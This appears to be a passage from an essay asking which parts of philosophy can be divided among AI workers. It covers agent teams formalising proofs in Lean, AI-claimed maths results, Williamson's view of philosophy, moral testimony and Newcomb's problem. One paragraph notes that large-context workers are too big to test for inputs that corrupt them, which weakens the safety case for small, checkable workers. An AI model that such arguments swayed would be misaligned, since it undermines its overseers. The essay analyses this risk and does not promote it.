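The model's error rate on short answers was roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, a million unchecked moves would contain about a thousand mistakes. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which they mostly were, although one awkward step needed 18 rounds of voting.

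The puzzle suits this treatment unusually well. The positions of the disks show the next worker everything it needs to know about earlier moves, whereas Dai's philosopher has a hidden state that no record contains. Every move under the given strategy has one correct answer, so the system only has to count identical votes. The researchers also put the strategy in the instructions, so the workers didn't have to devise it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insights, meaning ideas and plans, from execution, and say they tested only execution.

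In the case of the woman and the stopped clock, by contrast, voting would only identify the more popular answer. If 60 per cent of independent workers say that she doesn't know the time, and voting continues until one answer leads by ten votes, the majority's answer will win 98 per cent of the time. The result gives a worker who thinks the majority is wrong no reason to change their mind.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which some agents propose ways to split a task in two and others vote on the proposals. It did well in early tests on multiplying long numbers. This is a step towards dividing up the planning too, although several ways to split a multiplication are already well known. The researchers consider it an open question which kinds of task are hard to decompose.

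### Thirty thousand theorems

Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every inference. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents did this in 11 days, with only occasional advice from people about what to do next.

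Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped to build. Agents post exact theorem statements there, which other agents can use before anyone has proved them. A graph shows which theorems depend on which, so agents can pick unproved ones and work in parallel. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

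This is local checking on a very large scale. It works because a formal statement contains everything the next worker needs. An agent can rely on a theorem about elliptic curves without reading its proof, much as Ruthenis's workers can ignore the other parts of a domain once they know H. If a statement is false, the computer will reject any attempted proof, so the mistake only wastes time. With a philosophical principle such as "nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid", however, workers may interpret it differently and may approve it when it is false.

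The agents were also less isolated than the workers in Christiano's tree. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes excerpts from their reasoning, and several describe the sort of interruption that Byrnes expected factored cognition to lose. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. A day earlier, an agent took a little over two hours to finish a step that the team had expected to take weeks. It reported that this was mainly because a proof it had written two days before already contained the hard part "in disguise". A worker without memory would have had to rediscover that proof or know to look for it.

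Because Prove2Me checks each theorem separately, the whole proof still needed a final check. The agents planned to fetch the entire tree of theorems, recompile it elsewhere and confirm that no theorem depended on itself. A program can do this for a formal proof because every dependence is recorded, which is rarely true of a philosophical argument.

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents showed real ingenuity in finding many shortcuts and repairing many statements, but they had a published proof to follow, so they always knew that the theorem could be proved and roughly how.

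The same applies to the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry. Agents run by Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, translated it into about 16 million lines of Lean. According to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company imposed only a loose hierarchy and the agents found their own tasks. The company had been unsure this would work because so many definitions had to stay consistent.

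Human mathematicians provide better evidence about divided discovery. According to Scientific American, their proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, runs to some 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat the proof as a collective enterprise across generations and countries, in which trust and consensus were important. So a group can discover a proof in pieces, but these were professional mathematicians who worked on the problem for years and could talk to each other. Their work was much less divided than it would be in a tree of strangers.

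Even when a formal proof is perfect, people must still judge whether it proves the theorem they wanted, because code can't settle that. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper published with it. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, though a different one.

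A later proof, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, shows how people can make this judgement without following the whole argument. Five physicists confirmed that its formal version matched the problem, though they said they did not fully understand the 1,147 pages of ordinary prose, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They could do this because they had a precise statement of the problem to compare with the code. But to formalise the question of whether the woman knows the time, a philosopher would have to settle much of the dispute.

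### Who found the new ideas

AI systems now discover proofs as well as check them. OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems before its release. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the successful work would have cost about $2,000 at its usual prices. The model found each argument first, and put it into Lean only after people had helped write it up.

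In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions to 372 more problems, about 9 per cent of the 4,000 it had tried. *New Math from OpenAI* reports that a single model produced them, mostly from a single prompt, using about three hours of computing per solution. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's announcement that its models had a Yang–Mills proof in ordinary language on 9 September and finished the formal version on 16 October.

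In these cases the idea seems to have come from a system that had the whole problem in front of it, and the division into tiny steps came later. This is the arrangement in which one thinker supplies the ideas and a tree tests them. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a single prompt doesn't rule out copies working in parallel. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* also notes that OpenAI has published the internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems. The 10,000 agents that jointly solved a famous problem are a possible counterexample, although they could organise themselves as they liked.

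On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns turning an infinitely thin needle while sweeping out as little area as possible. Mathematicians had already confirmed the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and the new proof covers any number. OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. According to Hindustan Times, the company released the AI's output for both so that experts could begin to work out what the results mean. Knowing that an AI found a proof doesn't tell us whether one copy had the key idea during a long run or many copies assembled it, so neither result by itself is evidence for or against division.

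Some of the ideas may also be older than the runs that used them. One of Astra's ten proofs concerns how tightly spheres can fit together in many dimensions, and the mathematician Miller told Scientific American that its central argument first appeared in his 2016 paper. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. His remark supports dividing the work, but among ten experts who each understood the entire programme.

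A fair comparison would give the same open problems to one long run and to a tree of short ones, with the same total computing power. Mathematics is a good subject for this test because a computer can check the proofs. If the tree found far fewer proofs even with many more workers, that would support the one-mind and reframing premises in the subject where the obstacles they describe should be easiest to overcome.

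### When workers can read a library

The objection was first made about workers who read a few dozen words or work for fifteen minutes. Models in 2026 don't have these limits. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 accepts up to a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, or roughly 700,000 words of English. One of Ebert's reviews would take up about a thousandth of that space, and there would be room for several philosophical books and the main replies to them.

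Much of what was lost in the tree becomes possible again at this size. A worker can compare a principle about blame with the case of the driver who fell asleep, because it sees both. It can translate "his car and her car" as a whole remark. It can read the long record of failed answers that would make someone suspect the question. If it works for days, it can also revise its view of the early arguments as it reads the later ones, which is at least part of what Dai meant by a hidden state.

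But a model may have a text in view and still use it poorly. Meyerson and colleagues split their puzzle into single moves partly because models become less reliable as their context fills up. The Fermat agents had the same trouble, and their graph helped by giving them a record of the project. Researchers who built an AI theorem prover one component at a time found that adding a memory of earlier attempts improved it more than any other change except letting it revise its failed proofs. The most successful systems combine long-lived workers with a good external record, which is close to Zhu's suggestion that a tree would need a shared memory.

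Larger workers are also harder to check for safety, which was the reason for keeping workers small. Christiano already felt fairly unsafe with 10³⁰ possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are a million tokens long, so nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them for arguments that corrupt the worker. Models can also produce long records of work much faster than people can, but a system trained on those records learns to imitate a model instead of a trusted person.

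For most philosophical problems, critics should therefore withdraw the claim that no worker would ever see enough of the problem. They can still object that people cannot check philosophy in small pieces, because a person who receives a long argument from a worker who sees enough still has to read all of it, divide it up or take it on trust.

### A test on philosophy

None of these experiments used a philosophical question. Ought's participants worked on programming puzzles and film reviews, the small models moved disks, and the large teams proved theorems. Cooper and colleagues did use philosophical arguments, but their experts and models read each argument as a whole. Their ratings would make a first test easy to run. A researcher could cut the same critiques into steps, show each step to a different worker, and see whether the combined verdicts agree with the experts as well as the verdicts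 of a model that reads each critique whole.

Those texts are short, however, and the premise about checking matters most for long ones. A better test would use essays of about 10,000 words, newly written so that no model could have read discussions of them. Philosophers would write sound arguments and then plant one mistake in some of them. In 100 essays, the mistake would be within a single paragraph, where, for example, an inference might not follow. In another 100, finding it would require comparing distant passages. For example, "responsible" might mean having caused something in the second section and deserving blame for it in the seventh. A third set would have no mistake planted, to identify workers who object to everything.

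The same model would then look for the mistakes under three arrangements, with equal computing power:

- One worker reads the entire essay.
- A tree of workers reads one page each, and the worker at the top has to decide what to ask without having seen the rest.
- A similar tree also has shared notes that every worker can search and add to.

The second arrangement differs from Ought's, in which an expert who had read everything divided the work. If the premise about checking is right, the plain tree should do about as well as the single reader on mistakes inside a paragraph and much worse on other mistakes. With 100 essays of each kind, a difference between 80 and 60 per cent would be about three times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to luck.

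The researchers should then make the tree ten times larger. If that closes the gap, dividing the work only required a larger tree, as Christiano would expect. If only the shared notes close it, philosophy depends more on a lasting record than on a single mind. If neither closes it, the result is some evidence for the premise, since the test could have counted against it.

Planted mistakes would not test discovery, because somebody has already thought of them. To test it, the researchers could collect drafts whose authors changed their minds after a colleague showed them that they were asking the wrong question. Each arrangement would get the original draft, and philosophers would look for the colleague's point in the replies without knowing which arrangement had produced each one. They would also have to rate any objections the colleague had missed, without an answer key.

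## Which parts of philosophy can still be divided

Until somebody runs tests like these, the best evidence about dividing philosophy is the way philosophers already divide it among themselves. They specialise, publish small results and respond to one another's papers. If the subject advances in this way, bounded workers might be able to do much of it too.

### One science among others

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophy is a science in the broad sense of a systematic and critical inquiry based on evidence. In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the centenary of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, he distinguishes this from the narrow sense, which covers only natural sciences such as physics, with their experiments and measuring instruments. Mathematics and scholarly history, like philosophy, are sciences only in the broad sense. Philosophy's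 evidence includes logical proofs, everyday knowledge of the world, and judgements about actual and imagined cases.

Williamson also thinks philosophers underrate their progress because they imagine that natural scientists spend their time discovering exceptionless laws. Biologists mostly build better models, which are simplified mathematical descriptions that everyone knows to be inaccurate. Philosophers do something similar when they study uncertainty by imagining a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. They assume that the buyer knows how many tickets there are, although real buyers don't. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he says that biologists sometimes hire a model builder for a research team, and that philosophy is a very old but still immature science.

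*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, describes what this view would imply for AI. If philosophical methods are much like those of other sciences, an AI that can use the methods of those sciences should be able to use philosophical ones too. If philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some of them mediocre, many copies of an AI could work on its subproblems at the same time.

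Neither inference is secure. Williamson claims that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than the sciences differ from each other, but the sciences differ a great deal. A system that proves theorems may be no use for writing the history of a battle, although mathematics and history are both sciences in his sense. The second inference is insecure because a small contribution can require a lot of background. A historian's article about one town's tax records may fill only ten pages, but its author had to learn the handwriting, the law and the period. An AI worker can bring such background from its training, so the remaining question is how much of the current debate it has to see.

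The post's author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't very confident. Dai wrote in 2023 that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to work equally well for both. In reply to the post, Dai says that Solomonoff induction formalises science, and that logic and set theory formalise mathematics. He considers both formalisations very far from perfect, but says nobody has anything remotely similar for philosophy.

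Solomonoff induction is a rule for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It uses every computer program that would produce the data so far and gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a program that is ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight. The prediction is the weighted average of all these programs' predictions. No computer can carry out the rule in full, because no general method can determine which programs would produce the data. The rule still gives an exact meaning to the idea that a good theory fits the evidence and is simple. Set theory does something comparable for mathematics, since nearly every known theorem follows from a short list of axioms about sets.

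Dai's comparison explains why agents could prove Fermat's last theorem in separate pieces. It is less convincing about science. Scientists divided their work successfully for centuries before Ray Solomonoff published his rule in the 1960s, and very few use it now. They could work separately because experiments exposed their mistakes. A commenter on the post suggested that philosophy differs from other subjects mainly in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers. Contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics, and "reality doesn't push back" when a hypothetical case is difficult to test. This difference seems more basic. Philosophers lack a reliable method for discovering their mistakes, and a formalisation is only one possible method.

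In some areas, philosophers can check steps separately. Williamson says that a logical proof in philosophy may be exactly the same kind of thing as a mathematical proof. He also points to questions that philosophy shares with other disciplines. Linguists took possible-worlds semantics from philosophers. It explains what a sentence means by the possible situations in which it is true. Computer scientists use the logic of knowledge to study how information passes through a network. If those disciplines are making progress on such questions, he argues, philosophy must be making progress too. However, someone had already found a formal method in these areas, so they are a poor guide to the rest of philosophy.

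Williamson also wants more philosophers to work this way. *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk that criticises his methodology, summarises his advice as preferring precision to depth and using formal models where possible. Philosophers who took this advice would produce work that is easier to divide, but that would not show that the work they gave up could also be divided.

### Dividing the labour without trusting the results

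Scientists who divide their work usually accept one another's results, as the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example did, but philosophers are much less willing to. LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) summarises a paper on this by the philosopher Lewis Ross in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*. Ross observes that philosophers now specialise like scientists, breaking big questions into ever smaller ones and publishing thousands of papers on them. Yet they are notoriously sceptical about deferring to each other's published findings, and most publications seem to increase disagreement.

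A philosopher who reads that somebody has refuted an argument normally wants to see the refutation. A tree of workers cannot operate this way, because each worker has to use the answers from the workers below it without repeating the work behind those answers.

Alison Hills, who treats understanding as a set of abilities, has studied a similar reluctance in ethics. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is right. She asks a friend whose judgement is usually good, and when the friend says that eating meat is wrong, Eleanor believes it without thinking further. Many philosophers find this troubling, although they would not mind if she took the friend's word about the tax code. Hills (2013) discusses several explanations in *Moral Testimony*. Perhaps there is no moral knowledge, or nobody can pass it on just by stating it. Trusting others might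 damage a person's moral character. Or people may have a reason to gain moral understanding for themselves and use it to make their own judgements.

In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes two ways to teach someone. In transmission, the learner accepts a claim on the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, while in propagation the learner gets first-hand knowledge. To teach by propagation, Eleanor's friend could have described how farmers treat pigs, asked whether Eleanor would accept the same treatment for dogs, and let her think about the difference. If Eleanor saw the force of the argument herself, she could also work out what it implies about leather or eggs.

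Amplification relies on transmission. Suppose each worker in a tree asks ten others, and there are three levels below the top. The worker at the top receives ten answers. She would not have to find the arguments herself, but to see the force of every one, she would have to think through all 1,110 answers below her, which would take more than 92 hours at five minutes each.

It is not obvious that she needs to. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, accepts that testimony provides at most knowledge, not understanding. It denies that this makes relying on testimony bad, or that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. This seems right, since Eleanor can believe her friend today and think about the reasons tomorrow. *Should We Believe Philosophical Claims on Testimony?* (Allen 2019) argues that people should not accept philosophical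 claims in general on someone's word. But a developer who needs a system to act well might settle for knowledge without understanding.

The developer would still need to know whose word is reliable. If half of the specialists on a question hold one theory and half hold an incompatible one, at least half of them are wrong. Someone who believes a randomly chosen specialist will therefore be right at most half the time, however expert the specialists are. This disagreement is a better reason for philosophers to be cautious about deferring to specialists than the value of understanding is, and it applies equally to workers in a tree.

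Helen Beebee describes a way in which divided philosophy can be useful even if philosophers don't trust one another. *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (Beebee 2025) describes the discipline as a large machine that takes in proposals and criticism and produces theories that anyone can read. Its purpose is not to give philosophers beliefs or insights. A good objection is no worse if the person who raises it does not believe it. Beebee contrasts this view with Ernest Sosa's emphasis on first-hand insight, which people get by working things out for themselves. She agrees that such insight may be valuable but doubts that it is what the public pays philosophers for.

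On Beebee's account, a worker could contribute without understanding the whole subject or being convinced of anything. But her machine produces viable theories, not verdicts on which theory is true. A viable theory is reasonably complete, plausible by the profession's standards and consistent with the evidence, and she thinks there is more than one about almost anything that interests philosophers. A student can learn a great deal from comparing them, but a system that has to act must somehow choose one.

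Ross is more optimistic about trust. He suggests looking for progress in philosophy's small research communities instead of in the profession as a whole. On this view, extreme pessimism about philosophical testimony is a mistake, there is some reason to divide the labour, and many big questions may in a sense already have answers. Dividing the labour could work where members of a community share starting points that outsiders dispute. Philosophers who all believe that only well-being matters can use one another's results about how to compare populations, much as geometers use theorems. An outsider can accept only the conditional claim that one population is better than another if well-being is all that matters.

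Other philosophers doubt that such communities are close-knit enough. Alexander Bird holds that a group can know something even if no member knows it, and gives the community of semiconductor physicists as an example. Quentin Pharr thinks that some specialist communities in philosophy should meet Bird's standard but do not yet appear to.

Designers could copy the arrangement Ross describes by giving every worker in a branch the same premises and labelling each result with those premises. Workers could then trust answers from their own branch. But designers should not discard everything most workers reject. Ross (2020) points out in *How Intellectual Communities Progress* that many theories people now celebrate were at first too controversial to count as knowledge. Someone outside the branches would also have to decide which premises to act on, and that task may be much harder to divide than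 the work inside each branch.

### Ten tasks

The table grades ten common philosophical tasks, starting with those that divide best. The grades are informed guesses, since nobody has measured them.

| Task | What a bounded worker must see | What check exists | What is lost | How well it divides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing validity | The premises and conclusion, with a fixed sense for each term | A proof, or a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false | Whether a formal version matches the original prose | Very well |
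| Deriving consequences | A principle and the facts it applies to | Each step of the derivation | A sense of which consequences matter | Very well |
| Proving impossibility results | Exact statements of the conditions | A proof, which a computer can often check | Whether the conditions express what people care about | Well, once someone has stated the conditions |
| Finding counterexamples | The theory, often only a sentence or two | Other workers' judgement of the case | What the theory gets right elsewhere | Well |
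| Separating senses of a word | Every passage in which the argument uses the word | Using one sense throughout and rereading the premises | Senses that nobody has listed | Fairly well |
| Mapping a literature | One text at a time and a shared list of positions | Comparing each entry with its text | Links between texts with different vocabularies | Fairly well |
| Weighing intuitions | The case, the rival theories and what each explains | Agreement among independent judges | Reasons that the judges cannot state | Badly |
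| Choosing between conflicting principles | All the principles and the cost of giving up each | Whether the remaining principles are consistent | The judge's other beliefs about value | Badly |
| Choosing the framework | Earlier attempts and how they failed | Later success, if people can recognise it | Frameworks that nobody has proposed | Very badly |
| Deciding when to stop | The course of the whole inquiry | None that is reliable | The difference between a settled question and a neglected one | Very badly |

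Computers can already test the validity of some philosophical arguments. Kurt Gödel left an argument for the existence of God written as a few axioms and definitions in formal logic. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo tested it with theorem-proving programs in 2013. The programs confirmed that God's existence follows from an amended version by the logician Dana Scott. One of them also found that Gödel's original axioms contradict each other, which philosophers had not noticed in decades of discussion. Anyone who doubts the conclusion of Scott's version can still reject one of its axioms.

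Deriving consequences can do more damage to a theory. The logical empiricists, early twentieth-century philosophers, held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or verifiable by experience. A worker who knew nothing else about them could apply this principle to itself and notice that it seems to meet neither condition. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, Williamson (2025) thinks that this effective objection distracts from a more general one. The theory behind the principle needed a standard method of verification for every sentence, and its supporters never found one for most ordinary sentences. There are many ways to verify that Jo is at home, and English does not single out any of them. The worker would have refuted the principle without learning what was wrong with the theory behind it.

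Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns rules for combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options. One prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the last prefers C to A to B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so majority voting yields no consistent ranking. Arrow proved that any rule that always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options either sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, sometimes lets a third option affect how the group ranks two others, or makes one person a dictator. Workers could check his proof line by line, as they could check the conflict between the four claims about population. But Arrow had to choose the conditions that a rule should meet, and people still disagree about which one to relax.

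Williamson has used his lectures to create counterexamples to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. At the start of some talks, he said he was not using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. He later revealed that he had lied and had never given one. His listeners had therefore held a justified true belief that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation, but they did not know it, because they had inferred it from a lie. He uses the trick to show that judging an imaginary case, such as the stopped clock, takes the same ordinary abilities as judging a real one. If so, judging such cases requires no special faculty of intuition, and almost any competent worker can do it.

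Judging how much a counterexample should count is harder to divide into separate steps. For example, the sentence "If there were a largest prime number, mathematics would be unaffected" sounds false. The standard theory of such conditionals counts it as false only if there is a possible situation in which there is a largest prime and mathematics is affected. There cannot be a largest prime, so the theory counts the sentence as true. Many able philosophers thought this refuted the theory. Williamson was surprised at how readily they gave up a powerful and elegant theory because of a first impression. A worker who sees only the theory and the sentence will probably side with his opponents. To side with Williamson, the worker would need to know how well the theory works elsewhere and how much worse the alternatives are.

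A related mistake is to reject a model because its assumptions are false. Williamson says that philosophers who are not used to models often do this, which is like rejecting a model of the solar system because it treats the earth as a point. If a tree sent every proposal to a team of counterexample finders, the team would reject many useful models for the same reason.

Williamson's two senses of "science" show why it can be hard to separate a word's senses. Someone might argue that history is not a science, that only sciences are serious inquiry, and that history is therefore not serious inquiry. The first premise is true if "science" means natural science, but the second is plausible only if it means any systematic inquiry based on evidence. A worker can detect the equivocation by using one sense throughout and noticing that one premise no longer seems true. But the worker needs to see both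 premises, which could be a hundred pages apart in a book. Workers can also overlook a sense. Williamson complains that philosophers who claim to be clarifying a concept often tell people they must mean either A or B when there are other possibilities.

Mapping a literature suits a large team because most of the work is reading. One worker can record the position and arguments of a paper, and another can check that record against the paper. Beebee mentions Bird's idea that a scientific community's knowledge may include an article unread in a forgotten journal. A tree could find such articles more reliably than busy academics do. It would be less reliable at noticing that a paper on medical consent and a paper on promises make the same argument in different terms, unless one worker had read both papers or the shared list described arguments in a common vocabulary.

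Williamson's lecture suggests a partial check on intuitions, although he describes it for another purpose. Before researchers report that a chimpanzee was trying to do something, they may ask three graduate students to watch the same video separately, and accept the description only if all three agree. If each student were wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, all three would be wrong in only one case in 1,000. Workers could judge cases about knowledge or blame in the same way. But people who share a culture or a human bias do not make independent errors. Early surveys seemed to show that judgements about philosophers' cases varied with ethnicity and gender, but Williamson reports that most of these differences disappeared in more rigorous studies. This removes one reason to distrust the shared judgements, but does not show that they are true. As he says, a survey of whether people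 think capital punishment is permissible shows only what they think.

### Newcomb's problem

Choosing between principles can be difficult even when everybody agrees on the calculations. The physicist William Newcomb invented one such problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time about people who make either choice, has already guessed what the person will do. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

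| Choice | If the predictor expected one box | If the predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that would be the best news about the outcome. Someone who takes one box has good evidence that the money is there, and someone who takes two has good evidence that it is not. The average payoffs are

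one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory considers only what the choice can bring about. The predictor has finished, so the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that it contains the money, the payoffs are

one box: $1,000,000 × p
two boxes: $1,000,000 × p + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

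A tree can easily divide this work. One worker fills in the table, two others calculate the payoffs, and others check the sums. A further worker could calculate how good the predictor has to be for evidential reasoning to favour one box. If the accuracy is a, the payoffs are equal when

a × $1,000,000 = (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

so a = 0.5005. Evidential reasoning therefore recommends one box even if the predictor does only slightly better than a coin. This is useful to know, because somebody who finds one box obviously right at 99 per cent might hesitate at 51.

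The worker at the top then has two correct reports that recommend opposite actions, and cannot choose between them by doing more arithmetic. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 per cent favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31 per cent favoured taking one. Language models already score well on decision theory questions with definite answers, which are the part of the work that can be divided.

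To settle Newcomb's problem by comparing who ends up with more money, a worker would first need a view about what rationality is, in order to decide whether earnings are a fair test of it. A commenter on the post about Williamson described talking to somebody who admitted that people who take one box do better on average but still argued for taking two. Another commenter replied that the problem practically states this fact, so defenders of taking two boxes must have considered it. These defenders usually say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that anyone facing the boxes would still be $1,000 better off taking both.

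Beliefs about free will can also matter. The second commenter described an argument that some defenders of taking two boxes accept. It says that if everything people do follows from the past and the laws of nature, then nobody is free to choose between the boxes, because nobody can choose the past or the laws. A person should therefore ignore the possibility that their choice is perfectly predictable and, to whatever extent they are free, take the extra $1,000. Many philosophers reject the first step because they think a choice can be free even if it has causes. A worker who is given a question about boxes and money has no reason to expect the answer to depend on free will.

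Other cases favour other theories. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential reasoning seems to imply that one should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene, but abstaining would not prevent cancer. (Defenders reply that someone who already feels the taste learns nothing more by smoking.) If one worker sees only the box case and another sees only the gene case, they may well endorse different theories, each for a good reason. A vote would not reconcile them, because someone has to consider both cases and either decide which verdict to give up or find a theory that preserves both.

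Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed such a theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. Under it, people choose by considering what would happen if their way of making decisions produced one output or another, including wherever someone else has modelled it. The theory recommends taking one box, because the predictor may have modelled the person's way of making decisions, and it permits smoking, because the gene has not. It has critics, partly because it is unclear what would follow if a procedure produced an output that it does not in fact produce. But a tree built to choose between evidential and causal reasoning would have had no place for this proposal, because the list of options was part of the question. As with other reframings, someone first has to doubt that the list is complete.

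A tree can still prepare material for the decision by working out each theory's verdict in a thousand cases, finding the cases where the verdicts differ, and collecting the best defence of each verdict. One person could then spend a few weeks reading the results and form a view. That person would understand the dispute much better than a worker with fifteen minutes, although others who read the same material might disagree.

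### When to stop

Anyone who collects arguments in this way also has to decide when there are enough. After Williamson's lecture, an audience member asked about extreme sceptical arguments, such as the suggestion that we might be brains in vats. He answered that it is healthy for people to question their assumptions, but those who question too many end up suspending all belief and cannot recover. He compared self-criticism to a medicine that helps in small doses and kills in large ones, prescribed by a doctor who does not say how much to take.

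A designer could tell workers to stop after 100 rounds without a successful objection. If each round independently had a 3 per cent chance of producing one, all 100 would fail only about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The designer could then be fairly confident that the chance per round was below 3 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the rounds are independent and equally likely to succeed. Copies of one model may all miss the same objection, in which case 100 failed rounds would provide little more evidence than one.

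More varied critics, including people from traditions that do not share the usual assumptions, would help. But they would also raise more confused objections, and somebody would have to decide which ones to answer. The right number of rounds of criticism also depends on the purpose. A philosopher can publish a provisional conclusion and wait decades for a reply, while a system about to act on a view about which beings deserve moral concern may have only one chance to get it right. Whoever sets the number of rounds needs to know what will happen if the answer is wrong, and a worker who sees only one step of the argument usually doesn't know that.
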